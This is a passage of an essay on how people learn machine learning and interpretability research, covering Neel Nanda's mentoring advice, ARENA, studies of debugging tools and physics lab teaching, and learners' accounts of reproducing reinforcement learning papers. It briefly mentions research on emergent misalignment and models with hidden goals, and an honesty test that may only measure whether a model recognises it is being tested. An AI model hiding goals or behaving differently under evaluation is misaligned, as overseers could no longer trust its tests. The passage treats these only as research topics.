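Nanda gives little instruction on experiment design. "I'm not sure how to teach it other than through experience," he writes. His one recommendation is to study the main experiments in admired papers and work out what made them effective. Elsewhere he says a good experiment feels clean and reliable to him, while a bad one leaves him able to think of many other explanations. Someone who has designed few experiments can't yet rely on that feeling.

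For most of the slower skills, Nanda recommends finding a mentor. A mentor can suggest ideas, say which experiment to run first, challenge results the learner has become attached to, and press the learner to abandon a failing project. They can also point out skills the learner lacks and hadn't recognised as skills. Collins would call this relational knowledge, and a general guide can't supply it because its writer doesn't know what a particular reader is missing.

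Nanda argues that these skills take a long time to gain but very little time to use. He spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of researchers he supervises, or 18 hours over a 12-week programme. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

Nanda admits that many mentors are not great researchers, or have judgement that doesn't suit this field. Famous mentors are also short of time, so he suggests writing to the first author of a paper, usually a junior person, with a small question about their work. A learner without contacts can do this, though they may not get a reply.

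### What his scholars' results are worth

Nanda supervises new researchers through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentoring programme. Applicants to one 2025 round spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a write-up. About 32 went on to five weeks online, ending with a two-week sprint in pairs. The best eight or so then spent 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers. The next round followed the same pattern, with a first phase for about 32 people in February and March 2026, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list.

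Five of the eight scholars in one cohort had little or no experience of interpretability, and halfway through, some of them had helped explain emergent misalignment. Nanda writes that people new to the field often publish at a leading conference within a few months. He variously says that "typical" scholars, "almost all" scholars, or all recent scholars publish papers, and notes that many of the papers were too recent to have finished peer review. Seven former scholars do interpretability research at leading AI companies.

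These outcomes reach the top level of Kirkpatrick's model, but they are weak evidence about the written guides. The application tests research skill, so everyone admitted could already make progress on a new problem in 12 hours. Of the 33 people in his four most recent cohorts, 13 were studying or working in academic machine learning. Participants also had Nanda's supervision, a stipend and a partner, which someone reading the guide at home does not have.

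The results of participants who did not reach Berkeley are better evidence of what a lighter version of the program can do. In one round, Nanda helped 8 to 10 of them turn their sprints into papers, and five found other mentors. If about 24 people missed out, as the usual numbers suggest, at least a third wrote a paper after five weeks and some help. But they had also passed the 12-hour test, so they were already a selected group. The median participant in the online phase rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though this rating does not measure how much they learned.

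Publication is also an unreliable sign of good research. Nanda cites an experiment at a major conference in which a second committee would have rejected half the papers the first had highlighted, and he expects at least one paper he co-wrote in the previous year or so to be substantially false. In 2025 he wrote that his scholars had become strikingly better within six months, and he credited much of the improvement to better language models. Comparing successive cohorts therefore can't show whether his teaching improved.

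### Exercises for research taste

In his May 2025 post *My Research Process*, Nanda uses "research taste" to cover every open-ended decision in a project, including which problem to choose, which odd result to pursue and which experiment will be conclusive. Taste combines quick intuition, knowledge of how models and methods work, a view of what matters in the field, and enough conviction to continue after setbacks. Nanda warns that conviction usually comes well before good judgement, but he thinks it does beginners no great harm to pursue an idea they are sure of and discover that it was wrong.

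He compares training intuition to training a network, which needs many examples. Choosing a problem produces very few, because the result may take months. His exercises get round this by replacing the result with something quicker:

- Before asking a mentor a question, write down the answer you expect. If the mentor says something else, find out why.
- List at least 20 research ideas and score each out of 10, then compare your scores with the mentor's.
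- Read only the introduction to a paper, predict the methods and results, and check.
- Repeat the mentor's reasoning in your own words and ask what you missed.

A learner who scores an idea 8 when the mentor scores it 3 gets a correction that day. But the correction is only the mentor's opinion, and the idea might have worked. Practising this way teaches learners to agree with the mentor, which improves their judgement only as far as the mentor's is good.

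Papers have a different bias, toward successful results. Suppose ten groups try a method, it works for two, and only those two publish. A reader who always predicts success will be right about both papers but wrong about eight of the ten attempts. Nanda acknowledges this publication bias and tells readers to look for flaws, because even great papers have some and many papers are wrong.

The exercises can't replace the slow feedback, and Nanda doesn't claim they do. He expects research taste to take a long time to develop by any method and tells beginners to ignore it at first. Recording why an experiment seemed right before running it, then checking that reasoning against the result, is simple and may be the most useful habit, since it relies on real outcomes and doesn't require a mentor.

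### How quickly the advice has aged

Nanda's guides, including a short early one for people with a single weekend, show that several of his opinions changed between early 2023 and 2025.

| Topic | Early guides (2022–23) | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks trained on artificial tasks | The weekend project most likely to reach a satisfying conclusion | No longer recommended, because the results may not carry over to real models |
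| Circuits | A good project, including looking for a known circuit in another model | Worth learning, but finding a circuit is no longer enough by itself |
| Sparse autoencoders | Not among the weekend guide's suggested areas | Learn to use one, but avoid papers that only refine them slightly or try them on something new |
| Models that reason at length or have hidden goals | Not among the suggested areas | Among the most promising areas |

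Sparse autoencoders became fashionable and fell out of favour between the two columns. Researchers hoped they would split a model's activations into features that people could understand, and Nanda wrote some of the papers. By 2025 he thought they were useful, particularly for exploring a puzzling behaviour without knowing what to look for, but not the breakthrough he had hoped for. Wiblin summarises the interview in similar terms and calls them the field's biggest bet. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to linear probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. A beginner who followed the trend in 2024 could have spent months on sparse autoencoders, which are more complicated than probes.

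Nanda doesn't mind if beginners practice on an outdated topic, since they will throw the mini-projects away. He wants them to think about fads only when they start sprints. This advice works well for someone who reads the whole guide, but someone who finds only the list of 200 problems gets no warning about fads, and the list's size may make it look more current than it is.

Nanda updated the 2025 guide within three months, adding a note in December that pointed to newer posts on what he called a much more pragmatic approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* encourages researchers to start from problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, turns out well, and then to measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. Much of the proposed work isn't mechanistic interpretability. In a talk,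 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team keeps ideas that matter for AGI, suit interpretability researchers better than other people, and can be tested on today's models. MATS described his summer 2026 stream in similar terms.

Nanda's advice on how to work has changed far less. In both periods he told beginners to write code early, extend an existing paper, distrust their best result and try the simple explanation first. Newcomers still repeat it. *The Field at a Glance (2026)*, a beginner's post from April that draws heavily on Nanda's writing, warns of wrong conclusions, fancy-looking tests and traps that can waste hundreds of hours.

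Nanda's encouragement to publish may add to that problem. He thinks beginners overestimate the standard for a preprint or workshop paper, and that anything they learned in a project is worth writing up. He also tells them to include random examples, state the limitations and value a careful negative result above a weak positive one. But these habits take practice, and since publishing takes only an afternoon, beginners are likely to do it first. A mentor's review before publication would help, but people learning from the guide alone are the least likely to get one.

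## Controlled tests of written advice and guided exercises

ARENA, TARA and Nanda's mentoring programme have no comparison groups, so the best evidence comes from controlled studies of similar questions, most of which are small or come from other subjects. In machine learning, researchers have tested whether expert rules help novices find bugs. In physics, they have compared exercises that set out every step with exercises that leave decisions to the student.

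### Expert rules as automatic checks

*UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021) describes a tool that checks a training program against ten rules experts use for debugging. The rules come from lecture notes, textbooks, blogs and other sources, including Karpathy's recipe. Some checks run before training starts. For example, the tool warns about two layers with no activation function between them, because together they can do no more than a single layer. Others run during training, such as one for a learning rate outside the range from 0.0000001 to 0.01. Each warning explains the problem and suggests a fix, often with code to copy.

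Schoop and colleagues tested UMLAUT on 15 people, 14 of them graduate students, who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each person had 15 minutes to debug each of two short programs, one with UMLAUT and one without. The order varied, as did which program was paired with UMLAUT. Participants could search the web in both conditions. Each program had three planted bugs but ran without an error message. The programs trained a small image network in under a minute, so participants could test a guess quickly.

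| Program | Planted bug | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | No softmax before the loss | No better than chance |
| A | Dropout switches off 80% of the units | Roughly 6–20% lower |
| A | Pixel values left between 0 and 255 | Up to about 5% lower |
| B | Learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001 | No better than chance |
| B | No activation functions | Roughly 6–20% lower |
| B | Some validation pictures also in the training set | Up to about 5% lower |

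Participants found an average of 2.8 of the three bugs and fixed 2.5 with UMLAUT, compared with 1.8 found and 1.5 fixed without it. Both differences were statistically significant. Results varied widely without the tool and less with it. The average and spread imply that twelve of the 15 participants found all three bugs with UMLAUT and the other three missed one.

This is good evidence that programmers can turn some of an expert's debugging knowledge into software that helps novices. But the same people chose the rules and planted the bugs, and each bug breaks one of the rules. UMLAUT did much worse on faults its designers hadn't picked. *DeepFD* (2022), a paper on a competing tool, tested it on 52 faulty programs. UMLAUT raised a warning for 50 of them but diagnosed only 14 correctly. It was built for classifiers, so it often gave false alarms on other programs. Novices then have to judge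 which warnings to believe, which takes some of the experience the tool was supposed to replace.

The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone learned to debug, because Schoop and colleagues counted bugs while people were using the tool and didn't test the participants later without it. One participant worried about "Autograder-driven development", meaning that relying on UMLAUT made them less likely to examine the parts it had not flagged. Without the tool, this participant felt they had to read the whole program from top to bottom, which is the habit playbooks are meant to teach.

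A reader of Karpathy's recipe still has to remember the right check, notice that it applies, and run it correctly, while UMLAUT does all three for its user. A simple experiment could separate these steps by giving a third group the same ten rules on a sheet of paper. If the sheet helped about as much as the tool, novices mainly lacked information. If it hardly helped, they probably had trouble seeing when a rule applied, and a longer playbook would not solve that.

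### How far experienced tuners are ahead

Advice can help novices only to the extent that they perform worse than experts. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this difference in hyperparameter tuning. They gave 31 people up to two hours each to tune the same image network, with the same data, hardware and random seed. Participants could change 15 settings, watch the loss during training and stop a run early. The researchers then trained the network ten times with each participant's final settings and measured its accuracy on images not used for tuning.

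People with more months of experience tended to finish with a better network. The rank correlation was 0.60, although with only 31 people the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.8. More experienced participants also needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. The eight complete novices said most of their choices were guesses.

Part of the difference arose because most experienced participants began with the 11 optional settings at their default values, while novices started changing them straight away. Everyone who started from the defaults finished above 50% accuracy, whereas 320 random combinations of settings averaged about 42%. Starting from the defaults is easy to write down as advice, and Google's playbook similarly recommends beginning with a simple configuration and no extras. Anand and colleagues didn't give that advice to any of the novices, so their results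 don't show how much of the gap it would have closed.

The team also couldn't assign people experience at random. Someone who has trained networks for a year may also be a better programmer or more interested in the task. The team invited the experienced participants through its own deep learning course, where they may have picked up similar habits. The paper's test for differences between novices, intermediates and experts compares how spread out their scores were, not how high, so the correlation is better evidence. All the evidence comes from one network and one set of pictures.

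### Studying solutions and solving problems

ARENA asks learners to write code before they open the solution. For complete beginners, reading the solution first may be better. In the 1980s the psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues found that students who studied solved problems as well as practising did better than students who only practised, a result called the *worked-example effect*. The usual explanation is that beginners solve a problem by looking for any step that gets them closer to the answer, which takes up attention they need to notice the general method.

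The benefit of worked examples depends on how much the learner already knows. In 2001, Kalyuga et al. gave inexperienced mechanical trade apprentices either worked examples or problems to solve. In later tests, the apprentices who studied examples did better and found the work less mentally demanding. As apprentices gained experience, the examples became redundant and solving problems worked better, a pattern called the *expertise reversal effect*. Kalyuga and his colleagues found it again when they compared worked examples with free exploration in a task on writing equations for electrical relay circuits.

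Explanations that help beginners can hinder experts. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with notes added to a Shakespeare text. Shakespeare experts found the version with notes more difficult because they couldn't help checking each note against their own interpretation. An experienced programmer may have the same trouble with a notebook that explains every line.

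Teachers can deal with this by *fading*, which means starting with worked examples and gradually replacing them with problems. Salden tested fading with a tutoring program in a laboratory and in a classroom. In both, students learned more when the program adapted the fading to each student's understanding than when it followed a fixed schedule.

An interpretability course could fade the induction-head exercise like this:

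1. The learner reads a finished function that scores previous-token heads and explains each line to a partner.
2. The learner completes a half-written function for duplicate-token heads, with a test.
3. The learner writes the function for induction heads, with a test but no hints.
4. The learner gets a model and the question "Which heads copy from earlier text?", with no function, test or score.

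ARENA's notebooks do something like this across a chapter, and learners can open a solution whenever they like. But everyone gets the same hints, and those who most need the solution may not realise it. A short coding task at the start of each chapter could show learners where to begin.

Research on worked examples applies best to skills like writing a function or reading an array's dimensions, where a problem has a known method and a right answer. When students already get hints and corrections as they work, extra worked examples sometimes save time without raising their scores. ARENA provides both hints and tests, so it may gain less from worked examples than a course without hints or tests. The experiments offer little guidance on choosing a research question, since nobody can write out the solution in advance.

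### Physics classes with every step laid out

Laboratory classes in physics come closer to research, because students have to get a result from equipment that doesn't always work. In a traditional lab class, an instructor chooses the experiment, supplies the equations and tells students what to measure. These classes are usually meant to help students understand the lectures, and *Value added or misattributed?* (Holmes, Olsen and colleagues, 2017) measured whether they do.

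Holmes and Wieman (2018) explain the method in *Introductory physics labs*. The laboratory classes were optional, and students who took them differed from those who didn't, so comparing their exam marks directly would have been unfair. The researchers instead compared each student's marks on topics covered in the laboratory with the same student's marks on other topics. Suppose students who took the class scored 75% on the covered topics and 70% on the others, while students who skipped it scored 65% and 62%. The differences are 5 and 3 points, so the benefit of the class is 2 points, even though the groups differ by 10 points on the covered topics.

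The research covered nine courses at three institutions, with seven instructors and nearly 3,000 students. Laboratory classes took up about 30% of the teaching time. The benefit was no larger than 2% in any course and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all of them.

Interviews with 32 students who had also done a summer of real research suggested a reason. In the step-by-step classes, the only thinking they remembered doing was analysing data and working out whether they could finish on time. The instructor had already decided everything else, sometimes down to which buttons to press. In their summer projects, an adviser usually set the goal, but the students had to work out how to reach it and had time to get stuck and try again.

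ARENA's exercises also come with most of the decisions made. The physics result suggests that people who follow a well-designed procedure don't automatically do the thinking that went into designing it. It doesn't show that ARENA's exercises teach nothing, because the exams tested the physics from the lectures, not whether students could use the equipment. ARENA aims to teach learners to write the code, and they practise that directly.

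### Physics classes that leave decisions to students

Holmes, Wieman and the physicist Douglas Bonn designed another kind of class, which tells students what they have to decide but not what to choose. In one experiment, students compare how long a pendulum takes to swing when released from 10 degrees and from 20 degrees. Textbooks say the time is the same, and students' first measurements usually agree with the textbooks. The instructions then tell students to find a way to improve their measurements.

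The true difference is only about 0.011 seconds for a pendulum with a two-second swing. If a student's reaction time makes each stopwatch reading uncertain by 0.1 seconds, timing one swing can't show the difference. Timing 50 swings and dividing by 50 reduces the uncertainty to 0.002 seconds, which is small enough to show it. Students then have to work out whether they made a mistake or the textbook's rule is only approximate.

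*Teaching critical thinking* (Holmes, Wieman and Bonn, 2015) compared about 130 students who took a course of this kind with about 130 who had done the same experiments in the usual way the year before. Early in the course, the newer group had instructions to compare their measurements, decide what to do about any disagreement, and act on that decision. The instructors gradually removed these prompts, and by week 16 both groups had identical instructions.

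| | Decision-based class | Traditional class |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or proposed changes to their method at the end of the course, without a prompt | Over half | Almost none |
| Noticed in week 17 that their data disagreed with the model | Over three-quarters | About a fifth |
| Explained a similar disagreement correctly in a course the next year | 40% | 10% |

The last row is the most useful for judging a course, because those students had new instructors and new experiments. The researchers assessed what students did from their written work, whereas ARENA asks participants how confident they feel. But only about a third of the students took the later course, and the groups came from different years, though they had done equally well on tests of physics concepts. The decision-based class also taught some extra ways to compare measurements.

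A small change in the instructions can undo part of the benefit. Holmes, Kumar and Bonn (2017), in *Toolboxes and handing students a hammer*, followed three years of students who measured how strongly a block of plexiglass bends light. The students used three methods to measure the same number, which is about 1.48. Many misread the protractor and got about 2 from one method. Another method tended to give about 1.41, and the last about 1.47.

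One decision-based class spent the first half hour of the session learning to combine several measurements into a weighted average. The next year's class had learned this in an earlier session. The students who had just learned the technique were more likely to use it and less likely to compare their three results, which was the wrong choice here. With equal weights, 2, 1.41 and 1.47 average about 1.63, which matches none of the measurements and hides the mistake. Comparing them shows at once that something is wrong with the 2. The students seem to have assumed that they should use whatever they had just been taught, which had been true in earlier sessions.

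ARENA has the same pattern. A learner who has just read about activation patching will correctly use it in the next exercise, but gets little practice at deciding whether patching, a linear probe or reading the model's output is the best way to answer a question. A course could easily fix this by ending chapters with a few exercises that don't name the method.

The plexiglass experiment also suggests why silent failures are hard to catch. Between 79% and 88% of each group ended with an accurate result from the method where the common mistake gave 2, but no group exceeded 44% with the method that tended to give 1.41. Holmes and colleagues suspect that students investigated the larger discrepancy because it was obvious. A network that performs two percentage points worse than it should is much more like the smaller discrepancy.

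These comparisons use students from different years, so other changes between years may have affected the results. Smith, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Measurement of the Impact of Teaching Experimentation in Physics Labs*, avoided this problem by comparing both kinds of class within one course in the same semester. All the students had the same lectures, homework and exams. Those in the decision-based classes covered half as many lab topics but did just as well in the exams. They also experimented more like experts and had better attitudes to experimental physics. Smith told Physics World that worries about students learning less had slowed lab reform.

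Walsh, Lewandowski and Holmes also found, in survey responses from more than 20,000 students at over 100 institutions, that classes focused on experimental skills improved critical thinking more than classes that repeated the lectures. Universities chose which kind of class to offer, so the better teachers may have favoured the skills classes, but the controlled experiment found the same advantage, which makes this less worrying.

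These results apply to machine learning research better than the work on solved problems does, because deciding whether to trust a measurement is much the same skill in physics and machine learning. But first-year physics students differ a lot from ARENA participants, who may have doctorates and have chosen to spend five weeks on the subject. The physics students also had an instructor who had planned the surprising result and knew what it meant, whereas in research nobody knows this in advance. Even the decision-based classes don't test whether students can pick a question worth asking.

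### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would use performance tasks like those in the UMLAUT and Anand experiments to compare people who had been taught in different ways. It would need three groups of equally qualified applicants, assigned by lottery:

- **Full course:** the exercises with a partner, lectures and teaching assistants.
- **Materials only:** the same notebooks and playbooks, a timetable and no teachers.
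- **Waiting list:** no help from the organisers until the trial is over.

The waiting list is the ordinary comparison group, and the materials-only group shows how much of the benefit people can get at home. The second comparison is much harder to make, because if the course beats the notebooks by only 0.3 standard deviations, the trial needs about 175 people per group instead of 45. At its present size, ARENA would take two years to fill the first group, so several programmes would probably have to run the trial together.

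Everyone would do three tasks before the teaching starts and different versions of the same tasks afterwards.

| Task | What participants do | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Look for faults in four training programs, one of which has none | Correct diagnoses, minus false ones |
| Tuning | Improve a network in two hours with a fixed amount of computing power | Average accuracy of the final settings over ten runs, on unseen data |
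| Investigation | Spend a day finding out how a small model makes a certain decision, and write a report | Two graders judge the claim and the evidence for it |

The test should include a program without faults, because otherwise people who suspect everything would look like good debuggers. At least half the planted bugs should be of kinds the course doesn't cover, to show whether students learned more than a checklist.

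For the investigation, the organisers would build models whose behaviour they already understand, including some for which the obvious explanation is wrong. For example, a model might seem to judge film reviews by their emotional words when the organisers have trained it to go by length. A participant who compares short and long reviews containing the same emotional words would discover this, while one who looks only at emotional words would probably report a false result with confidence. Two graders would score the reports independently, and the organisers would publish how often they agreed. The graders would know how each model works, but not who wrote a report, which group the writer was in, or whether it was written before or after the teaching.

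An AI assistant may find some planted bugs in seconds, so allowing assistants might hide what a person knows, but banning them would make the test unlike real work. The organisers could have everyone debug two programs with the same assistant and two without one.

The organisers should also plan for dropouts by keeping everyone assigned to a group in its results, including those who gave up after a week, and paying them to come back for the tests. If only the people who finish the notebooks take the final test, the materials-only group will look better than it is.

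A second round of tests six months later would show whether the skills last. Applicants on the waiting list could not take the course until after those tests, or the organisers would lose their comparison. Some keen applicants will find another course in the meantime, so the organisers should ask everyone what else they studied.

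## What learners say they had to learn by doing

Nobody has run a trial like that, but many learners have described working from guides, courses and papers. Their accounts can't measure how much a guide helps, but they show where people got stuck and whether a better text might have helped. The most detailed accounts come from reinforcement learning, where a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent's actions produce its training data, so a small bug can spoil the data as well as the learning.

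### Eight months on one paper

Rahtz (2018) describes a side project in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a post on his blog Amid Fish. He had heard that reproducing papers was a good way to improve at machine learning, and he chose one in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements instead of a programmed reward. A network called the reward predictor learns from people's choices between pairs of video clips, and the agent trains on the predictor's output.

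| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | About 3 months, meant as a pessimistic estimate | About 8 months |
| Getting the agent to learn in a first test environment | Supposed to be simple | Four times as long as writing the first version of the code |
| Cloud computing | No figure given | About $850 |

Events outside the project caused part of the delay. The second row is more informative, because it means writing the code was only a fifth of the work needed to reach a first success. The bill covered 442 hours on GPUs and 7,700 processor-hours on ordinary machines, and he could also use his university's computers for free.

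Rahtz's worst bug took a couple of months to find. The program sent the game's images to two training processes, one for the agent and one for the reward predictor, and he had forgotten to rescale the images for the second. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so it gave no sign of a problem with the images. Then he gave the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and training improved far more than he could explain. He was tempted to keep the improvement and move on, but he stopped to ask why it had worked. Subtracting one frame from the next sets every unchanged pixel to 0, which removed the large background values that had been causing the trouble. Rescaling the images would also have fixed it.

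Rahtz calls this habit noticing confusion. He distinguishes confusion from other discomfort, such as embarrassment about ugly code, which a programmer can often ignore for a while. He advises always following confusion up, but he once ignored a small, unexplained drop in the program's speed and so missed a bug for several months.

Rahtz also had to change how he debugged. Trying the first idea that comes to mind is quicker than thinking when a test takes seconds, but it uses up a week when each run takes ten hours. He began spending up to an hour listing possible causes and choosing the run that would best tell them apart, and once spent several days thinking without starting any runs. If there are eight equally likely causes, testing one a night finds the right one after four or five nights on average. Choosing runs that each rule out half the remaining causes finds it in three.

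Two other habits supported this one. He kept a log of his current goal, his thoughts, the question each run was meant to answer, and the results. Before launching a run, he also asked how surprised he would be if it failed. If he wouldn't be very surprised, he imagined that it had failed, guessed why, and fixed that first.

Near the end he found that a setting he had trusted worked only some of the time on a task that involved moving a dot to the centre of a square. He ran three more copies of the job that had originally succeeded, and only one learned. A setting that works a third of the time has only about a 4% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so repeated runs are more likely to expose it than a single run. But repeating runs is expensive. Training an agent to play the video game Pong took ten hours, so testing one idea with three random seeds cost about $15.

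Rahtz thought the project had greatly improved his engineering but hardly improved his research ability, which he had wanted to develop. The paper had already given him the question and a method that worked. He suspected that reading influential papers and writing critiques of them would have taught him more about finding good ideas. For someone who wants both skills, he suggested extending a paper that comes with clean code, as Nanda later did.

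### OpenAI's Spinning Up

In November 2018 the AI company OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course on deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks. The course offered short, readable code for newcomers, an introduction to the theory, exercises and a reading list. OpenAI supported it intensively for three weeks after the release and now fixes only serious bugs (OpenAI, 2018).

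*Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (Achiam, 2018), the essay that accompanies the course, lists Rahtz's post among its references. Achiam's main advice is to write the standard algorithms from scratch, starting with the simplest, which takes about 80 lines of code. Most of the others take 250 to 300. He tells learners to debug on tasks easy enough that an experiment takes under five minutes. If the agent doesn't learn, he wants them to assume there is a bug before they change any hyperparameters. He also wants at least three random seeds for every result, and preferably ten.

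Rahtz, by contrast, warns people not to write their own reinforcement learning algorithm when it is one part of a larger system, because they won't know which part is broken. This is compatible with Achiam's advice, because his learners practise on one algorithm at a time and can compare their results with published ones.

OpenAI also included an exercise in diagnosing a bug, which is rare in courses. Learners get a hint about which lines to examine, explain why an agent is failing, and say whether other hyperparameters would have hidden the bug.

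For some learners, written material was largely enough. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* is by a learner who started in 2020 without knowing what a policy was (the agent's rule for choosing actions). After about 360 hours over six months of evenings and weekends, half of them spent on prerequisites, the learner had reimplemented key algorithms and was very pleased with the result. *ARENA learning experience* records 42.7 hours of solo work by another learner, who found the exercises helpful but probably covered only part of the material. According to *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a 2025 guide by someone who had taken the London course, participants pair-program for six or seven hours a day, or about 130 hours over four weeks.

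### Details that someone could have written down

The author of *Challenges of Spinning Up* (2023) implemented all six of the course's algorithms and ran into two gaps in the text. One concerned DDPG, a method that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the future reward they lead to. The second network learns to match this target:

target = reward + (1 − d) × discount × estimated future reward

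The course's description sets d to 1 when an episode ends, which removes the future reward from the training target. But an episode can also end because the program reaches a time limit, and d should be 1 only if the agent fails. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and the discount is 0.99, so its estimated future reward is 100. At the time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The learner's code gave 1, so the network learned that a successful agent's position was almost worthless. The learner spent considerable effort finding this bug, and after the fix the results closely matched OpenAI's.

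The other gap was in PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods. The learner filled it using OpenAI's reference code and a blog post listing 37 implementation details. In hindsight, the learner would have consulted other people's code sooner.

Both gaps are what Collins calls relational knowledge, since a sentence would have filled the first and someone had already written up the second. *Reinforcement Learning Implementation Tips and Tricks* exists because newcomers have trouble finding such details. Stevens collected his own in *Tips & Tricks for Training Neural Networks* (2024) over "many, many failed attempts". He found, for example, that parameter sizes that are multiples of 64 make training 10–25% faster, a tip beginners can use without repeating his failures.

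Advice about how to work seems harder to pass on. *Training Deep Learning Models* describes how its author, in December 2022, was almost in tears on reading Karpathy's recipe because it covered so much of what the author had learned the hard way. The author had been telling other people that training networks takes patience and attention to detail, but "this point and its implications weren't going through people's minds". The reaction is good evidence that Karpathy's advice is accurate, but the author had learned the lesson before reading it, and colleagues who heard it without the experience apparently ignored it.

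### Telling a bug from a bad setting

Several attempts at self-study stalled when the agent learned badly and the learner couldn't tell whether the code or the settings were the cause. *Pong from Pixels Without Reading Pong from Pixels* is by a maths and physics graduate who followed Spinning Up's introduction fairly well but couldn't do the exercises. After working through much of two textbooks, the graduate implemented several algorithms on a simple balancing task. Some agents learned, but then their performance collapsed, and others took hundreds of attempts to start learning. The graduate moved on to Pong without ever finding out whether the code had serious bugs.

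The first Pong agent trained overnight for a million frames and played no better than chance. The graduate suspected the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and raised it from 0.99 to 0.999, so that a reward 100 steps away counted for 90% of its value instead of 37%. The next agent clearly learned to return the ball, and the graduate attributed the improvement to the higher discount factor.

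That may be right, but the post doesn't mention repeating either run. If each setting worked a third of the time, as with Rahtz's dot, the first run would fail and the second succeed 22% of the time by chance. The graduate had read Rahtz and Achiam, who warn about this, and called their advice very good.

Other learners also had trouble with reinforcement learning. *DQN Maze Solver* describes an agent that solved very simple mazes almost perfectly, but says of the project as a whole, "I didn't really succeed". In *How to Tame Your Deep RL* (2025), a practitioner reports never having managed to make a simulated humanoid stand up with PPO, although researchers they know have done it. Another method, SAC, has worked very well for the practitioner.

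Much of this skill can be written as a procedure. A learner can run someone else's tested code several times on the same task with the same settings. If the tested code learns and the learner's code doesn't, the fault is probably in the learner's program. If neither learns, the settings or the task are more likely to be at fault. Rahtz recommends part of this procedure, which is to check how easily a standard algorithm can learn the task before doing anything else. The Pong graduate avoided other people's code because using it felt like cheating, and so lacked the willingness to run a check that takes extra nights and may give an unwelcome result.

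### Trusting a result

The ARENA participants who wanted clearer standards for a good evaluation also wanted to know how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Much of this can be written down. For example, a one-hour notebook could explain why the difference between scores of 62 and 55 out of 100 could easily be luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) covers similar questions for that field, such as how long to run an agent and which algorithms to compare it with.

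Judging whether a set of questions measures the intended ability is harder. A writer can list known traps, such as a test of honesty that may only measure how well a model recognises a test, but each new method brings traps that nobody has found yet. An engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod moved on from the ARENA exercises to independent experiments on GPT-2. The series that includes *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists a planned post about two tools that gave opposite answers to whether a particular attention head mattered. The author of an exercise would have chosen the tool, but here the engineer has to work out why the two disagree before believing either. A tutorial can cover the disagreement once somebody has explained it, but the next learner will face a different one.

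### Knowing when to stop

Rahtz tells readers to expect to be stuck for several weeks at a time and to be confident that they will get through. Nanda's limits for beginners are a few hours before changing approach and two days before considering another project. Under those limits, Rahtz would probably have given up long before he found his bug.

Rahtz knew that other researchers had made the method work and published it, so the fault had to be in his version. A researcher with a new idea has no such assurance, which makes persistence much riskier. The 2025 guide by the ARENA alumnus advises someone who is stuck on an exercise to work out which piece of information is missing, take only that piece from the solution, and return to the problem. This is good advice, but it only works when a solution is available.

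A text could easily state the distinction but would still leave the hard cases to judgement. The Pong graduate stopped when the agent was losing most of its games, to avoid endlessly tweaking something that basically worked. That was reasonable for someone who wanted to learn, but too early for someone who needed a reliable agent.

Cases would help beginners more than rules. Collins wanted physicists to report how many attempts a result had taken. A collection of abandoned machine learning projects that recorded when and why each was stopped would give beginners something to compare with their own projects. Such records are rare because people seldom write up projects they drop, though they could.

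### Time, machines and other people

People learn some lessons by running experiments that take a lot of time or computing power. The Spinning Up learner compared agents on six tasks with three random seeds each. This took about seven days on one machine, and the learner discovered a wrong setting after five. Rahtz's rule of doubling an already pessimistic estimate and Hugging Face's precautions for long runs are easy to write down, but most people lack the chance to practise them. One reader of Nanda's 2025 guide agreed that beginners should avoid projects that need a lot of computing power, but pointed out that employers value experience with many GPUs. People without access to such machines can't get that experience by reading.

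Some learners also lack time to absorb the material. Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth course thought it was too short. Those who wanted more time mostly wanted it to review the material, organise what they had learned, or catch up after falling behind, rather than to cover more content.

In *Deco's Quick takes*, a software engineer describes taking ARBOx, a short course in Oxford. Deco was often the weaker partner in pair programming because of gaps in linear algebra and PyTorch, and found that being shown something by a patient partner was worth twice as much as struggling alone. Afterwards Deco stopped trying to keep ARENA's pace and spent several weeks on the fundamentals, with flashcards and extra reading. A book can teach the fundamentals, but a reader without a partner or teacher may take longer to discover which gaps matter. The ARENA alumnus similarly expects people working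 alone to get stuck more often and for longer.

### Choosing a question

A reader of Nanda's guide asked him how a beginner can tell, before running any experiments, whether an unexplored question is promising or has an obvious answer. Nanda replied that this was basically research taste, and repeated his advice to ignore taste at first and concentrate on learning to do anything at all. Another reader admitted to following links from one piece of advice to the next, doubting each plan and getting much less done.

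Achiam goes further than most writers and describes three ways to find a project. A researcher can improve an existing method, attack a task that nobody has solved, or define a new kind of problem. He warns that small improvements may fail and leave no clue about what to try next, while an unsolved task may need a breakthrough that nobody is close to. A researcher who defines a new kind of problem will probably have to design a benchmark, which can be a huge challenge, and he adds that such problems "come up when they come up". His account helps readers recognise what kind of project they have, but not judge whether it is any good.

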